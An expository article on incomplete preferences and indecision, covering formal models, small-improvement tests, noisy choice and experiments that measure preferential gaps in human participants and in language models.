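# Measuring incomplete preferences and indecision in humans and language models

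## What an incomplete preference is and why ordinary choices hide it

The standard theory of preferences in economics and decision theory assumes that a person can compare any two options: they prefer one, prefer the other, or are indifferent, which means finding them exactly equally good. Economists call this assumption completeness, and a person's preferences are incomplete if it fails for at least one pair. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) gives the example of a patient choosing between a treatment that should add twenty years of life at 70% of full quality and one that should add fifteen years at 90%. The patient may be unable to say which is better and may also deny that they are equally good.

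Doubts about completeness date back to the founding of modern utility theory in the 1940s. Its founders, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither say which of two options they prefer nor call them equally good. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the theory's axioms. He thought it inaccurate as a description of people and, unlike the other axioms, hard to accept even as a standard of rationality.

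Incomplete preferences are hard to measure because experimenters observe choices, and a person who has to choose will pick something whether or not they have a preference. Language models pose the same problem, since researchers usually measure their preferences by making them choose between pairs of outcomes. A model's "preference" here means a pattern in its answers, in which the model behaves as if it had a ranking, whatever the mechanism inside it. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses the word in this sense.

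### Definitions

One relation is enough to define the rest. Write A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B", which economists call weak preference. For any pair there are then four possibilities:

- A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not: strict preference for A, written A ≻ B.
- B ≽ A holds and A ≽ B does not: strict preference for B.
- Both hold: indifference, written A ~ B.
- Neither holds: A and B are incomparable. Some authors call this a preferential gap.

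Completeness rules out the last case. A separate assumption, transitivity, states that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

If weak preference is transitive, so is indifference. Suppose A ~ B and B ~ C. Then A ≽ B and B ≽ C, so A ≽ C. The same steps in reverse give C ≽ A, and hence A ~ C. Transitivity also means that any improvement breaks a tie. Let A+ be A with a sweetener, a small but clear improvement, so that A+ ≻ A. If A ~ B, transitivity gives A+ ≽ B. B ≽ A+ cannot hold, because A would then be at least as good as its own improved version, so A+ ≻ B.

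Incomparability need not be transitive. A person may be unable to rank A against B, or B against A+, and still find A+ plainly better than A. Karni and Vierø therefore start from strict preference and group together all the pairs in which neither option is strictly better. They note that this grouping is intransitive when preferences are incomplete, and they find the true ties within it by looking at how each option compares with everything else. *The Myth of the Indifference Curve* (Mandler, 2025) similarly defines two options as indifferent when the same things are better than both and the same things are worse than both. On this view, indifference between A and B depends partly on how they compare with other options, so a question about A and B alone cannot establish it.

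### Two models of where the gaps come from

In Aumann's approach a person has a set of utility functions instead of just one, where a utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, summarise the model in one line:

A ≽ B if and only if E[u(A)] ≥ E[u(B)] for every u in the set U.

E stands for expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If A has higher expected utility under one function in U and B has higher expected utility under another, the person cannot rank them. If U contains a single function, the person can rank every pair and the model reduces to ordinary expected utility.

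A job seeker is comparing two jobs, each scored for salary and leisure on scales with no upper limit. Job A scores 80 for salary and 20 for leisure, while job B scores 20 for salary and 80 for leisure. The job seeker cannot decide whether to weight salary at 0.6 and leisure at 0.4, or the other way round.

| Job (salary, leisure) | Salary 0.6, leisure 0.4 | Salary 0.4, leisure 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
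| B (20, 80) | 44 | 56 |
| A (80, 20) | 56 | 44 |
| A with a raise (85, 20) | 59 | 46 |
| A with a large raise (110, 20) | 74 | 56 |

A wins 56 to 44 when salary counts for more and loses 44 to 56 when leisure does, so the jobs are incomparable. Raising A's salary to 85 improves its score on both weightings, but A still trails B by ten points when leisure counts for more. A becomes the better job only when its salary reaches 110, where it ties with B on the leisure weighting and wins on the other. B becomes the better job only when A's salary falls to 60, where B wins or ties on both weightings. Between 60 and 110 neither job ranks above the other, and a sweetener of 5 is too small to change that. Karni and Vierø use the width of this range as a measure of incompleteness. For a gamble, the width is the difference between the smallest sum of money that is clearly better than the gamble and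 the largest sum that is clearly worse.

The same construction appears in practical decision analysis. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes methods that take two rankings of the alternatives, keep only the comparisons on which both agree, and can leave the other pairs incomparable.

The economist Truman Bewley put the set in a person's beliefs. His decision maker has one utility function u but a set Π of probability distributions:

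A ≽ B if and only if E[u(A)] ≥ E[u(B)] under every probability distribution π in Π.

Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment used gambles that fit this model. One paid $2 if a dictionary's word of the day on a future date was a verb, and $14 otherwise. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a verb is anywhere from 40% to 60%, and values money in proportion to its amount. The gamble is then worth between $6.80 and $9.20, and this person cannot rank it against a sure $8 or a sure $8.50. A person can also have both a set of utility functions and a set of probability distributions, in which case A ≽ B requires the inequality to hold for every combination of the two.

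Exact indifference is rare in these models. Gerasimou shows in *On the indifference relation in Bewley preferences* that, under general conditions, Bewley's decision maker cannot be indifferent between two different money gambles once the set of probabilities is rich enough. This is easy to see with only two possible states (verb or not), because a gamble's expected utility is then a straight line when plotted against the chance of a verb. Two gambles tie over a whole range of chances only if their lines coincide, which means they pay the same in both states. Likewise, two jobs tie on both weightings only if they have the same salary and the same leisure. So someone whose preferences fit one of these models is probably using the word "equal" loosely if they apply it to two quite different options.

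### Choices and tastes

A forced choice, which accepts only "the first" or "the second" as an answer, hides all of this. Experimenters usually record the answer as a strict preference. If they do so for every pair, the recorded preferences will be complete whatever the respondent thought, because no permitted answer could count against completeness.

The economist Michael Mandler separates choices from tastes for this reason. Choices are what people end up with, and they are complete by construction because even a person who does nothing ends up with what they already have. Tastes are people's judgements about which option is better, and these may have gaps. In *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler points out that people who cannot judge still have to act. They may stay with the status quo, or take the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without thinking it better than the alternatives.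 *Choices without preferences* (2025), a paper in *Psychological Review*, similarly splits the theory of rational choice into a theory of preference and a theory of "implementation", which covers the policies that turn incomplete preferences into definite choices.

How much could better observation of choices recover? From a single choice, nothing: Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, finds that one-shot behaviour cannot separate indifference from incompleteness. Sequences of trades can. Suppose the job seeker holds job A at a salary of 85, swaps it for B, and then swaps B for A at 80. Neither swap goes against the job seeker's tastes, yet together they lose five points of salary for nothing. Swaps between truly indifferent options never lead to a worse outcome. (Inertia, the habit of keeping the current option unless another is clearly better,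 would have prevented the loss.)

Choices from larger menus can also help distinguish indecision from indifference. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, dispute the common belief among economists that preferences revealed by choice must be complete. Offered only A and B, the job seeker might accept either. If A at a salary of 85 is added to the menu, the job seeker would reject the original A, which is plainly worse, but could still accept B. If A and B had been equally good, the improved A would have beaten both. The job seeker's pattern violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard consistency rule, and Eliaz and Ok build their theory on a weaker version of it. To detect this pattern, an experimenter needs the full list of options a person would accept, but an ordinary trial records only one pick.

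The answer to a forced choice can also depend on how the experimenter asks. Cailloux and Destercke recount a study by Amos Tversky and colleagues about two programmes for a polluted beach. One would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, the other partially for $250,000. When 104 people chose between them, 48% took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people saw the programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally good. Only 12% of their answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up. Cailloux and Destercke count such reversals as evidence of incompleteness. This conclusion depends on their definition, which requires a preference to stay the same when irrelevant details of the presentation change. People who had complete preferences but were misled by one of the two questions would have produced the same figures.

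### What a 50% choice rate can mean

People and language models often answer the same question differently on different occasions. The usual tool for such data is the random utility model, in which the chance of choosing an option rises with its utility advantage and noise accounts for the rest. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) traces the approach to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work of 1927. In Thurstone's version each option has an average utility μ, and random noise with standard deviation σ shifts it every time the question comes up. The respondent picks whichever option is higher at that moment. If the noise is independent and follows a bell curve,

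P(A chosen over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 gives each option a single score θ and replaces the formula with e^θ_A / (e^θ_A + e^θ_B). In both models equal utilities give a choice rate of 50%.

The reverse inference is unsafe because different kinds of respondents can produce a 50% rate. An indifferent person might answer at random. The job seeker might think of salary half the time and leisure the other half, and pick A or B accordingly. A third person might rank A above B but answer very noisily. If the average utilities are one unit apart and σ is 1 for each option, this person chooses A 76% of the time. If σ is 10, the rate falls to 53%, and it takes more than a thousand repetitions to distinguish that from an even split.

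A sweetener only partly helps to tell these cases apart. With A's salary at 85, the indifferent person should choose A every time, while the job seeker still chooses each job half the time. But the noisy respondent's choice rate would hardly change either, so a sweetener's failure to shift choices doesn't prove that the options are incomparable.

The job seeker's choices do show one pattern that the usual kind of noise cannot produce. If every option carries independent noise from the same distribution, choice rates obey a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this rule, if someone chooses A+ over A at least half the time and A over B at least half the time, they choose A+ over B at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The job seeker always chooses A+ over A and chooses A over B half the time, so under the rule they would always choose A+ over B, but they do so only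 half the time.

Chawla and colleagues searched for violations of this rule in the forced choices of seven openly available language models, using four sets of fifty items: jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly all cases they found more violations than a single ranking with independent noise could explain. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the models' choices better, which resembles the job seeker's case. But city populations and half-lives have a correct order, and the mixture fitted to one small model, OLMo 3 7B, still contained the equivalent of nearly five rankings of cities by population. Comparing populations involves no conflict of values, so a mixture of rankings is weak evidence of incomplete tastes.

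### How researchers ask a language model

To ask a language model a pairwise question, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, describe two possible states of the world, label them "Option A" and "Option B", ask "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and instruct the model to respond with only "A" or "B". One of their pairs compares saving a child from terminal illness with saving the weights of an OpenAI model from permanent deletion. Language models generate text by random sampling, so one answer is not enough, and Mazeika and colleagues submitted each prompt ten times in most experiments. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) keeps the same question and adds a version in which the model reasons in writing before it answers.

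Many models also tend to choose a particular position or label regardless of the options' content. Mazeika and colleagues present each pair in both orders and average the results. Chawla and colleagues add random labels and four wordings of the question. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), models have to carry out the task they pick. Several showed large position biases, which the analysis removes with an extra term in a Bradley–Terry model.

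When we average over both orders, a model that always answers "A" picks each outcome 50% of the time, the same as a model that splits its choices evenly within each order. Mazeika and colleagues interpret that 50% as indifference. Their definitions mention preferential gaps, pairs that an agent leaves undecided, but a prompt that allows only "A" or "B" as an answer cannot record them.

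## Small improvements as a test in people

The small-improvement test starts with two options that a person cannot rank, and checks whether a sweetener settles the choice. It comes from a philosophical argument that some pairs of options are neither better, worse nor equal. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, credits the argument to Ronald de Sousa, who stated it in 1974 in terms of preference and indifference. Joseph Raz later restated it for rational judgements about value. Chang's version runs as follows:

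1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse than B and not equal to B.

Her example compares a career in corporate law with one in philosophy. Another $1,000 a year makes the legal career better than it was, but someone who could not rank the two careers before may still be unable to rank them.

The conclusion depends on the rule that any improvement breaks a tie, which follows from transitivity. Raleigh (2023), in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, objects that the argument therefore works only for someone who already has a reason to keep transitivity and give up completeness. A critic could equally say that A and B are tied and that the rule is false. Mandler's definition of indifference avoids this objection. It requires anything better than one option to be better than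 the other, and A+ is better than A but not better than B. However, this is a strict notion of equality, and it may not be what people mean when they call two careers equal.

*Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) describes a person who is "insensitive to mild sweetening". This person prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but has no preference between A+ and B, or between A and B+. Sweetening both options makes for a stronger test. In a complete and transitive ranking, either A is at least as good as B, so A+ beats B, or B is at least as good as A, so B+ beats A. Someone who does not prefer A+ to B or B+ to A therefore has no such ranking, and the experimenter can establish this without asking them to compare A and B.

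### The pattern in choices

Eliaz and Ok's method looks for the same thing in what people choose. The table lists everything that an indifferent person and an indecisive person would accept from each menu:

| Menu | Indifferent between A and B | Indecisive between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A or B | A or B |
| A+, A | A+ | A+ |
| A+, B | A+ | A+ or B |
| A+, A, B | A+ | A+ or B |

The two people choose differently only when A+ and B are on the same menu. The indecisive person's choices from the last menu violate the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, someone who accepts A when B is available cannot accept B and reject A from another menu containing both.

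If each trial records a single pick, the pattern that suggests indecision is A over B, B over A+, and A+ over A. No complete and transitive ranking allows all three, since the first two picks would make A at least as good as A+. An indecisive person will not always produce this pattern, and one who picks at random whenever undecided will produce it a quarter of the time. A respondent with a complete ranking could also produce it through one careless answer.

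### Rival explanations

An improvement might fail to create a preference because it is too small to notice. In 1956 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce described a row of coffee cups, each with slightly more sugar than the one before. A drinker may be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups and still clearly prefer one end of the row to the other, so indifference is not transitive. In Luce's model, a person prefers one option to another only if its utility is higher by more than a threshold.

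Checking that A+ beats A does not fully rule out this explanation. Suppose the threshold is 1, and A, B and A+ have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1.2. The person notices that A+ is better than A but cannot separate B from either, so all three premises appear to hold even though the utilities are complete. Hare's two-sided version also improves B, and if the same improvement raises it to 1.7, the person will notice that B+ is better than A. A single threshold cannot produce Hare's pattern, because any sweetener large enough to notice will make A+ noticeably better than B or B+ noticeably better than A. A threshold can explain the pattern only if it is larger for unlike options, such as coffee and tea, than for two cups of the same coffee.

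Alternatively, the person may have a ranking without knowing it. Chang replies that someone who has tasted a sharp, pungent coffee and a soothing, fragrant tea may judge that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still would not taste better than the coffee. This person has all the relevant facts and special authority over how things taste to them. The reply is less effective where nobody has such authority. *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism, and Incomparability* (Flanigan and Halstead, 2018) gives the example of whether St Paul's Cathedral or the Eiffel Tower is more impressive, which a person could simply be wrong about. For cases like these, Chang argues that anyone who blames ignorance has to explain why careful people make the same mistake so regularly. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes the ignorance view as a minority position among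 philosophers.

Ignorance also explains what people say better than it explains what they choose. Suppose a person thinks that A could be anywhere from ten points worse than B to ten points better, with even chances either way. They will say that they don't know which is better. But the average difference is zero, so if they choose by expected value, they should always take A+, which is A with a sweetener worth one point, over B. If they ignore the sweetener, they must not be choosing by expected value.

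The lawyer's salary could be raised one dollar at a time, from a level where the legal career is clearly worse than philosophy to one where it is clearly better. Chang finds it implausible that a single dollar could change the legal career from worse to better, so there must be a salary at which it is neither. The two careers can't be equal at that salary either, because then fifty cents less would make the legal career worse and fifty cents more would make it better. This resembles the ancient puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap. The philosopher John Broome suggested that "better than" is vague, and on a view like his, it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better at the salaries in between.

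Chang answers that people can settle a borderline case of baldness by stipulation, whereas someone torn between two careers still has a real question to resolve. The dispute matters less for measurement. A person for whom "A is better than B" is neither true nor false has no settled ranking to report and may respond to sweeteners just as a person with a preferential gap would, so the small-improvement test cannot be used to distinguish them.

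### Using the test when choices are noisy

*Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) extends Eliaz and Ok's method to people whose choices vary from one occasion to the next. In practice, an experimenter needs three rates: how often the person chooses A over B, A+ over B, and A+ over A. If the person's preferences are incomplete, the first two rates should be about the same and the third close to 100%. Smith points out in *The random thickness of indifference* that even a tiny improvement breaks indifference in a standard random utility model. Under that model, the person should therefore choose A+ over B at least slightly more often than A over B.

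Detecting a small rise takes a lot of data. For rates near 50%, the number of trials needed for each comparison is roughly

n ≈ 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the size of the shift, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. Telling 55% from 50% takes about 1,570 trials of A against B and as many of A+ against B. Showing that any shift is smaller than five points takes slightly more, about 1,700 of each. A rise from 50% to 90%, by contrast, shows up with about 20 of each. So it is cheap to rule out a person who is truly indifferent and rarely makes mistakes, but expensive to rule out a very noisy one.

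Nobody will answer the same question 1,570 times with fresh attention, and pooling answers from many people can make a group look undecided when none of its members are. If half the group firmly prefers A and the other half firmly prefers B, the group chooses A 50% of the time, and a sweetener does not change that. The experimenter has to repeat the questions for each person or ask first whether they have a preference.

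Checking that A+ beats A helps to measure noise only if noise affects every comparison equally. Suppose a person's feelings about law swing widely from day to day. The swings affect A and A+ equally, so they cancel out when the person compares the two. With a sweetener worth 1, shared swings with a standard deviation of 10 and separate noise of 0.3 for each option, A+ beats A 99% of the time. If feelings about B swing just as widely but independently, A+ beats B only 53% of the time. This person has a complete ranking on any given day but still looks incomplete on the test. Whether that result is a mistake is debatable, since someone whose priorities change daily is not very different from someone with several standards at once.

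### Experiments with sweeteners

Few experiments have tried the test on people, and most of the figures come from two papers by the same two philosophers. In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) recruited participants online and asked 99 of them to compare a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist. Participants could answer "better", "worse" or "neither better nor worse". They then compared the two careers again with two extra holidays added to the lawyer's, and finally compared the legal career with and without the holidays. Another 97 people compared jobs at two similar law firms.

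Responses to the law firms were consistent with a tie. Of the 92 people who at first ranked neither firm higher, 78 chose the one with extra holidays and only nine stayed undecided. Of the 42 who ranked neither career higher, 33 stayed undecided. A second study, which used one dollar as the sweetener, found a similar contrast between choosing an outing with friends or sport and choosing between two gyms. Messerli and Reuter argue that ignorance of the facts is unlikely to explain the indecision in the second study, since most people know what sport and an outing with friends are like.

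In *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice* (2017), Reuter and Messerli had participants name their own pairs of options they could not rank. The table combines the results of both papers and covers only people who initially ranked neither option higher.

| Options | Sweetener | Undecided between A+ and B | Share of these who said A+ beats A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer or artist | Two holidays | 79% | 61% |
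| Friends or sport | $1 | 60% | 71% |
| Two drinks | 5% discount | 38% | 29% |
| Two events | 5% discount | 37% | 21% |
| Two courses of study | 5% discount | 51% | 59% |
| Two countries, for one year | $1 a week | 47% | 33% |
| Two countries, for 25 years | $1 a week | 54% | 52% |

The last column shows why it is necessary to check that participants prefer A+ to A. Across drinks, events and courses, 64 of 151 participants stayed undecided after the discount, but only 26 of them said that the discounted option was better than the same option at full price. The other 38 may have ignored the discount. When Reuter and Messerli asked 103 new people only to compare the discounted and full-price versions, between 85% and 91% preferred the discount, so the earlier questions had evidently changed how the first group answered.

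Reuter and Messerli suggest that people sort options into coarse categories, much as a teacher gives essays letter grades, and that they ignore a discount too small to change the category. People may also have repeated "neither better nor worse" out of habit. An experimenter could reduce both effects by asking people to compare options A+ and A first, or on another day.

They also conclude that people affirm all three premises more often when a decision is important. The evidence for this is mixed. They acknowledge that a 5% discount is worth far more on a course than on a drink. The difference between one year abroad and 25 years, with the weekly dollar held fixed, could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.084). Both papers describe people who affirm all three premises as violating transitivity. These people violate negative transitivity, under which A+ cannot be preferred to A if A+ is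 not preferred to B and B is not preferred to A. Incomplete preferences can break that rule even when weak preference is transitive.

Messerli and Reuter asked roughly 70 people who could not rank law against architecture how many extra days of holiday would decide the matter. Those asked about law wanted 11.4 days on average, and those asked about architecture wanted 7.0. If the careers had been exactly equal, a single day should have been enough for anyone who values holidays. The number of days was almost uncorrelated with how much people valued holidays (r = −0.07). Messerli and Reuter take this as evidence that the careers are roughly comparable, because if they were strictly incomparable, people who care more about holidays should have needed fewer of them to choose. But the answer scale ran from 0 to 21 days and had no option for "no number would be enough", so every participant had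 to name a threshold. The model with several utility functions also predicts a finite threshold, as with the job seeker who needed a large raise.

All these choices were hypothetical, and participants answered each question only once, so the results cannot show how much of the indecision was noise. Qiu and Ong (2017), in *Indifference or indecisiveness: a strict discrimination*, approach the same distinction by measuring what participants would pay to randomize. Their participants can either pick one option from a pair or set the probability that each option determines their payoff.

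## Asking people directly whether they can rank two options

Participants who told Messerli and Reuter that neither career was better could have meant that the two were equal or that they could not compare them. Offering both answers can remove this ambiguity. Nielsen and Rigotti trace this approach to the 1980s, when Cohen, Jaffray and Said asked people to compare gambles with sure sums of money and accepted "I do not know" as well as indifference. About 10% of their participants showed indecision. The experimenter then chose for them, so anyone who disliked handing over the choice had a reason to invent a preference. Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015) removed this reason. Their participants could mark any comparison as "not sure" but still had to name the point at which they would switch from one option to the other, and 87% were unsure at least once. The tasks differed in other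 ways too, but people probably admit to not knowing more often when they don't have to give up the choice.

### Gambles on a dictionary's word of the day

In the October 2022 version of their paper, Nielsen and Rigotti analyse the answers of 639 Americans recruited online. Participants compared each of two reference gambles with the same list of 25 gambles. The list included both reference gambles, so participants also compared each one with itself. Each gamble paid one sum if the Merriam-Webster dictionary's word of the day three days later was a verb, and another if it was not. One reference gamble paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and the other paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise.

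Participants went through these 50 comparisons twice, once with forced answers and once with unforced answers, in random order. The forced version accepted only "I rank Gamble 1 above Gamble 2" or the reverse. People who did not know, or who ranked the gambles equally, were told to pick whichever answer fitted best. The unforced version added "I rank Gambles 1 and 2 exactly the same" and "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2". Nielsen and Rigotti chose many of the payoffs to make ranking difficult for someone who thinks the chance of a verb is about one third, so their results don't show how often people are undecided about gambles in general.

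### Paying people to admit that they don't know

In the forced version, the researchers could simply pay people the gamble they picked. An answer of "I don't know" picks nothing, so for the unforced version Nielsen and Rigotti based payment on a choice that participants never saw. One of their two methods worked as follows:

1. The researchers take every answer in which the participant ranked one gamble higher or called the two equal, and leave out every "I don't know".
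2. From these answers they estimate how strongly the participant dislikes risk.
3. They use the estimate to predict whether the participant would prefer ($14, $2) or ($9, $5), a pair that was not among the questions.
4. The participant receives the predicted gamble.

Someone who thinks there is a one-third chance of a verb and cares only about average winnings should prefer ($14, $2), which pays $10 on average, to ($9, $5), which pays $7.67. A more cautious person might prefer ($9, $5). If participants guess when they cannot rank a pair, the guess may distort the estimate and win them the wrong gamble. Saying "I don't know" avoids this, but saying it about an easy pair loses useful information.

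The other method needed no estimate. The researchers began with ten random gambles. Each time a participant preferred a gamble to the reference gamble, the researchers replaced one of the ten with an improved copy of the preferred gamble, which paid at least a dollar more whether or not the word was a verb. If the participant answered "I don't know", the ten gambles stayed the same. The participant then had an even chance of receiving the reference gamble or a random one of the ten.

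A payment rule is incentive compatible if nobody can gain by answering untruthfully, whatever they prefer or believe. Neither method meets this standard. A participant who expected the ten starting gambles to be excellent would not want to replace any of them, and one whose attitude to risk did not fit the researchers' formula might gain by misreporting that attitude.

In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) raise this objection and add that participants cannot teach the algorithm to randomize. For example, tossing a coin between ($14, $2) and ($5, $19) pays $9.50 on average if there is no verb and $10.50 if there is one. Someone who dislikes having their payoff depend on the dictionary might prefer the coin toss to either gamble. This preference is complete, but none of the four answers expresses it, so the person might choose "I don't know".

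Nielsen and Rigotti concede that their methods are not strictly incentive compatible, but argue that participants answered truthfully anyway. The two methods create different incentives to answer untruthfully, yet participants answered "I don't know" 2.6% of the time under one and 2.7% under the other. The rates would also have matched if participants had ignored the payment rules, and most saw only an outline of those rules, while 27% opened the detailed explanation. In a further group of 166 who were all shown the details of the estimation method, 31% said "I don't know" at least once, compared with 41% when reading the details was optional (p = 0.071). The stakes were also low, since only one in ten participants received a bonus, which averaged $12.10. The answers are best treated as self-reports from people with a mild incentive to answer carefully.

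### How often people said they didn't know

Of the 639 participants, 252 (39%) said "I don't know" at least once. These participants gave that answer in only 3.3 of the 50 comparisons on average, and nobody gave it in more than 17. Excluding comparisons of a gamble with itself, the whole group said "I don't know" in 2.1% of comparisons with the reference gamble ($9, $11) and 3.3% of those with ($14, $2). They said "Exactly the same" more often, at 4.5% for each reference gamble.

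This is surprising, because exact ties should be rarer than preferential gaps in the models of Aumann and Bewley. But whole-dollar payoffs made ties unusually easy to find. If someone puts the chance of a verb at exactly one third and cares only about average winnings, ($14, $2) ties with ($6, $18), ($7, $16) and ($12, $6), and ($9, $11) ties with three others on the list. Participants' own estimates clustered around one third, with a smaller group near one half, so some of the reported ties may have been real.

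Participants also used the two answers differently. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% answered "exactly the same" and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. Nielsen and Rigotti plotted each gamble as a point on a graph, with one payoff on each axis, and measured its distance from the reference gamble. From the reference gamble ($14, $2), the average distance was 9.20 for gambles participants could not rank and 5.96 for those they called equal. From ($9, $11), the distances were 6.32 and 4.72. People seem to have more trouble with large trade-offs than with small ones, though some may have called nearby gambles "exactly the same" because the difference was too small to matter to them.

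Another check resembles the small-improvement test. If participants cannot rank a gamble against the reference gamble, they should not prefer the reference to an improved version of the first gamble that pays more whether or not the word is a verb. When participants did rank such an improved gamble against the reference, they preferred the improved gamble 87% of the time. The figure was 90% when they had called the original gamble equal to the reference, so the check does not distinguish indecision from indifference. It counts only strict preferences, whereas a small-improvement test would also have to measure how often people still could not rank the improved gamble.

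Nielsen and Rigotti tested whether people would say "I don't know" when they had good reason to. They hid some payoffs from 200 new participants, telling them only that $x and $y were between $0 and $20.

| Comparison | One ranked higher | Exactly the same | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| ($14, $x) and ($14, $x) | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| ($14, $x) and ($8, $x) | 94% | 4% | 3% |
| ($14, $x) and ($14, $y) | 13% | 51% | 36% |
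| First pair with complicated formulas | 46% | 6% | 48% |
| Second pair with complicated formulas | 39% | 11% | 51% |

Hiding a payoff did not make people say "I don't know" when the payoff made no difference to the comparison. In this treatment 76% gave that answer at least once, nearly twice the share in the main experiment, so most people will use it when they need it. But these participants lacked facts, which does not imply that their preferences were incomplete. Someone who knows nothing about $x and $y has no reason to expect either to be larger, so ($14, $x) and ($14, $y) are tied under expected utility theory. Half of the participants also called them a tie, and the 36% who answered "I don't know" may have meant only that they did not know the payoffs.

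Response times in the main experiment provide little further evidence. Participants took 8.84 seconds on average to state a strict preference, 9.73 seconds to call two gambles equal and 10.49 seconds to say they didn't know. Neither of the two longer times differed significantly from the time for a strict preference (p = 0.147 and p = 0.076). In the forced version, participants took about as long on pairs they could not rank in the unforced version (7.68 seconds) as on pairs they did rank there (7.59 seconds).

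### Imprecise beliefs or imprecise tastes

Incompleteness can come from beliefs, as in Bewley's model, or from tastes, as in Aumann's. Nielsen and Rigotti found evidence that imprecise beliefs were not the main cause in their experiment. They asked participants how likely the word was to be a verb and whether they were sure of their estimate. The 47% who were unsure could give a range, which spanned 19 percentage points on average. Unsure participants were only slightly more likely to say "I don't know" at least once when ranking the gambles (43%, against 36% of those who were sure, p = 0.075), and people with wider ranges were no more likely to say it. One participant who was sure that the chance was 40% still could not rank 14 pairs.

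The researchers then replaced the dictionary with a random draw from a few cards, each marked "verb" or "not a verb", so about 300 new participants knew that the chance was one third or one half. Only 11% were unsure of the probability, but 37% still said "I don't know" at least once, nearly the same as in the original experiment. The researchers also compared people with similar estimates. Near one third, card participants who were sure of the chance said "I don't know" in 3.1% of comparisons, against 2.9% for dictionary participants who were unsure. Near one half, the rates were 2.0% and 3.0%, so uncertainty about the probability may have contributed there.

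Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that incompleteness comes more from imprecise tastes than from imprecise beliefs. "Tastes" here covers every source of incompleteness that remains once people know the probabilities, including trouble working out what a gamble is worth. Someone who has a settled attitude to risk but cannot do the arithmetic might also say "I don't know", as many participants did with the complicated formulas.

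The conclusion may not extend to other kinds of uncertainty either. Halevy and colleagues had people bet on which of two shapes was larger. Everyone wants to bet on the larger shape, so only their beliefs about which shape is larger can be imprecise. Yet many people made choices that broad classes of complete preferences cannot explain.

### Comparing forced and unforced answers

When participants had stated a strict preference in the unforced version, they reversed it in the forced version 14% of the time. Reversals were most common for pairs that other participants could not rank. Across the comparison gambles, the share of people who reversed their preference correlated with the share who said "I don't know", at 0.83 for one reference gamble and 0.80 for the other. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that reversals reveal incompleteness that people are unaware of. If reversals count as incompleteness,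 98% of participants have incomplete preferences.

The 98% figure is much less striking given that each participant stated about 45 strict preferences in the unforced version. If each preference had a 14% chance of reversing, 99.9% of participants would reverse at least one, and even with a 5% chance, 90% would.

Ordinary mistakes could produce a reversal rate of this size. In a few comparisons, one gamble paid more whether or not the word was a verb, and participants still failed to rank it higher 11% of the time. If each answer had an independent 7.5% chance of being wrong, two answers to the same question would disagree about 14% of the time. A uniform error rate would not explain why reversals cluster on certain pairs, but random utility models predict more errors when two gambles are close in value, and people may also find these pairs hard to rank. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that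 their data cannot separate incompleteness from random variation in choice. Sweetening one gamble in each reversed pair would help separate the two, since a moderate sweetener should stop most reversals that come from a near tie but might not stop those that come from a wide preferential gap.

Forced answers were also less transitive. The researchers could check this because participants compared each gamble with both reference gambles and the reference gambles with each other. Violations made up 4.0% of cases in the forced version and 1.7% in the unforced version, or 3.3% counting violations that involved reported ties. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues also found that people chose more consistently when they could pay to put off a choice than when they had to choose.

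Incompleteness and indifference seem to explain only a small part of this difference. In the forced version, 29% of violations involved a pair that the participant had called equal or unrankable in the unforced version, but so did 22% of the cases without a violation. The violation rate was therefore about 5.2% with such a pair and 3.7% without one. If the cases with such a pair had also had the lower rate, the overall rate would have fallen only from 4.0% to about 3.7%. Participants may have answered the forced questions less carefully. They stated strict preferences about a second faster in that version, although they also had two fewer answers to read.

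### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked online participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney, given each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children. Some participants could also answer "flip a coin". Unlike "I don't know", this answer describes an action rather than a state of mind, so the reason for choosing it is unclear. A person might choose the coin because they cannot rank the patients, because they rank them equally, or because they think that nobody should make such a choice.

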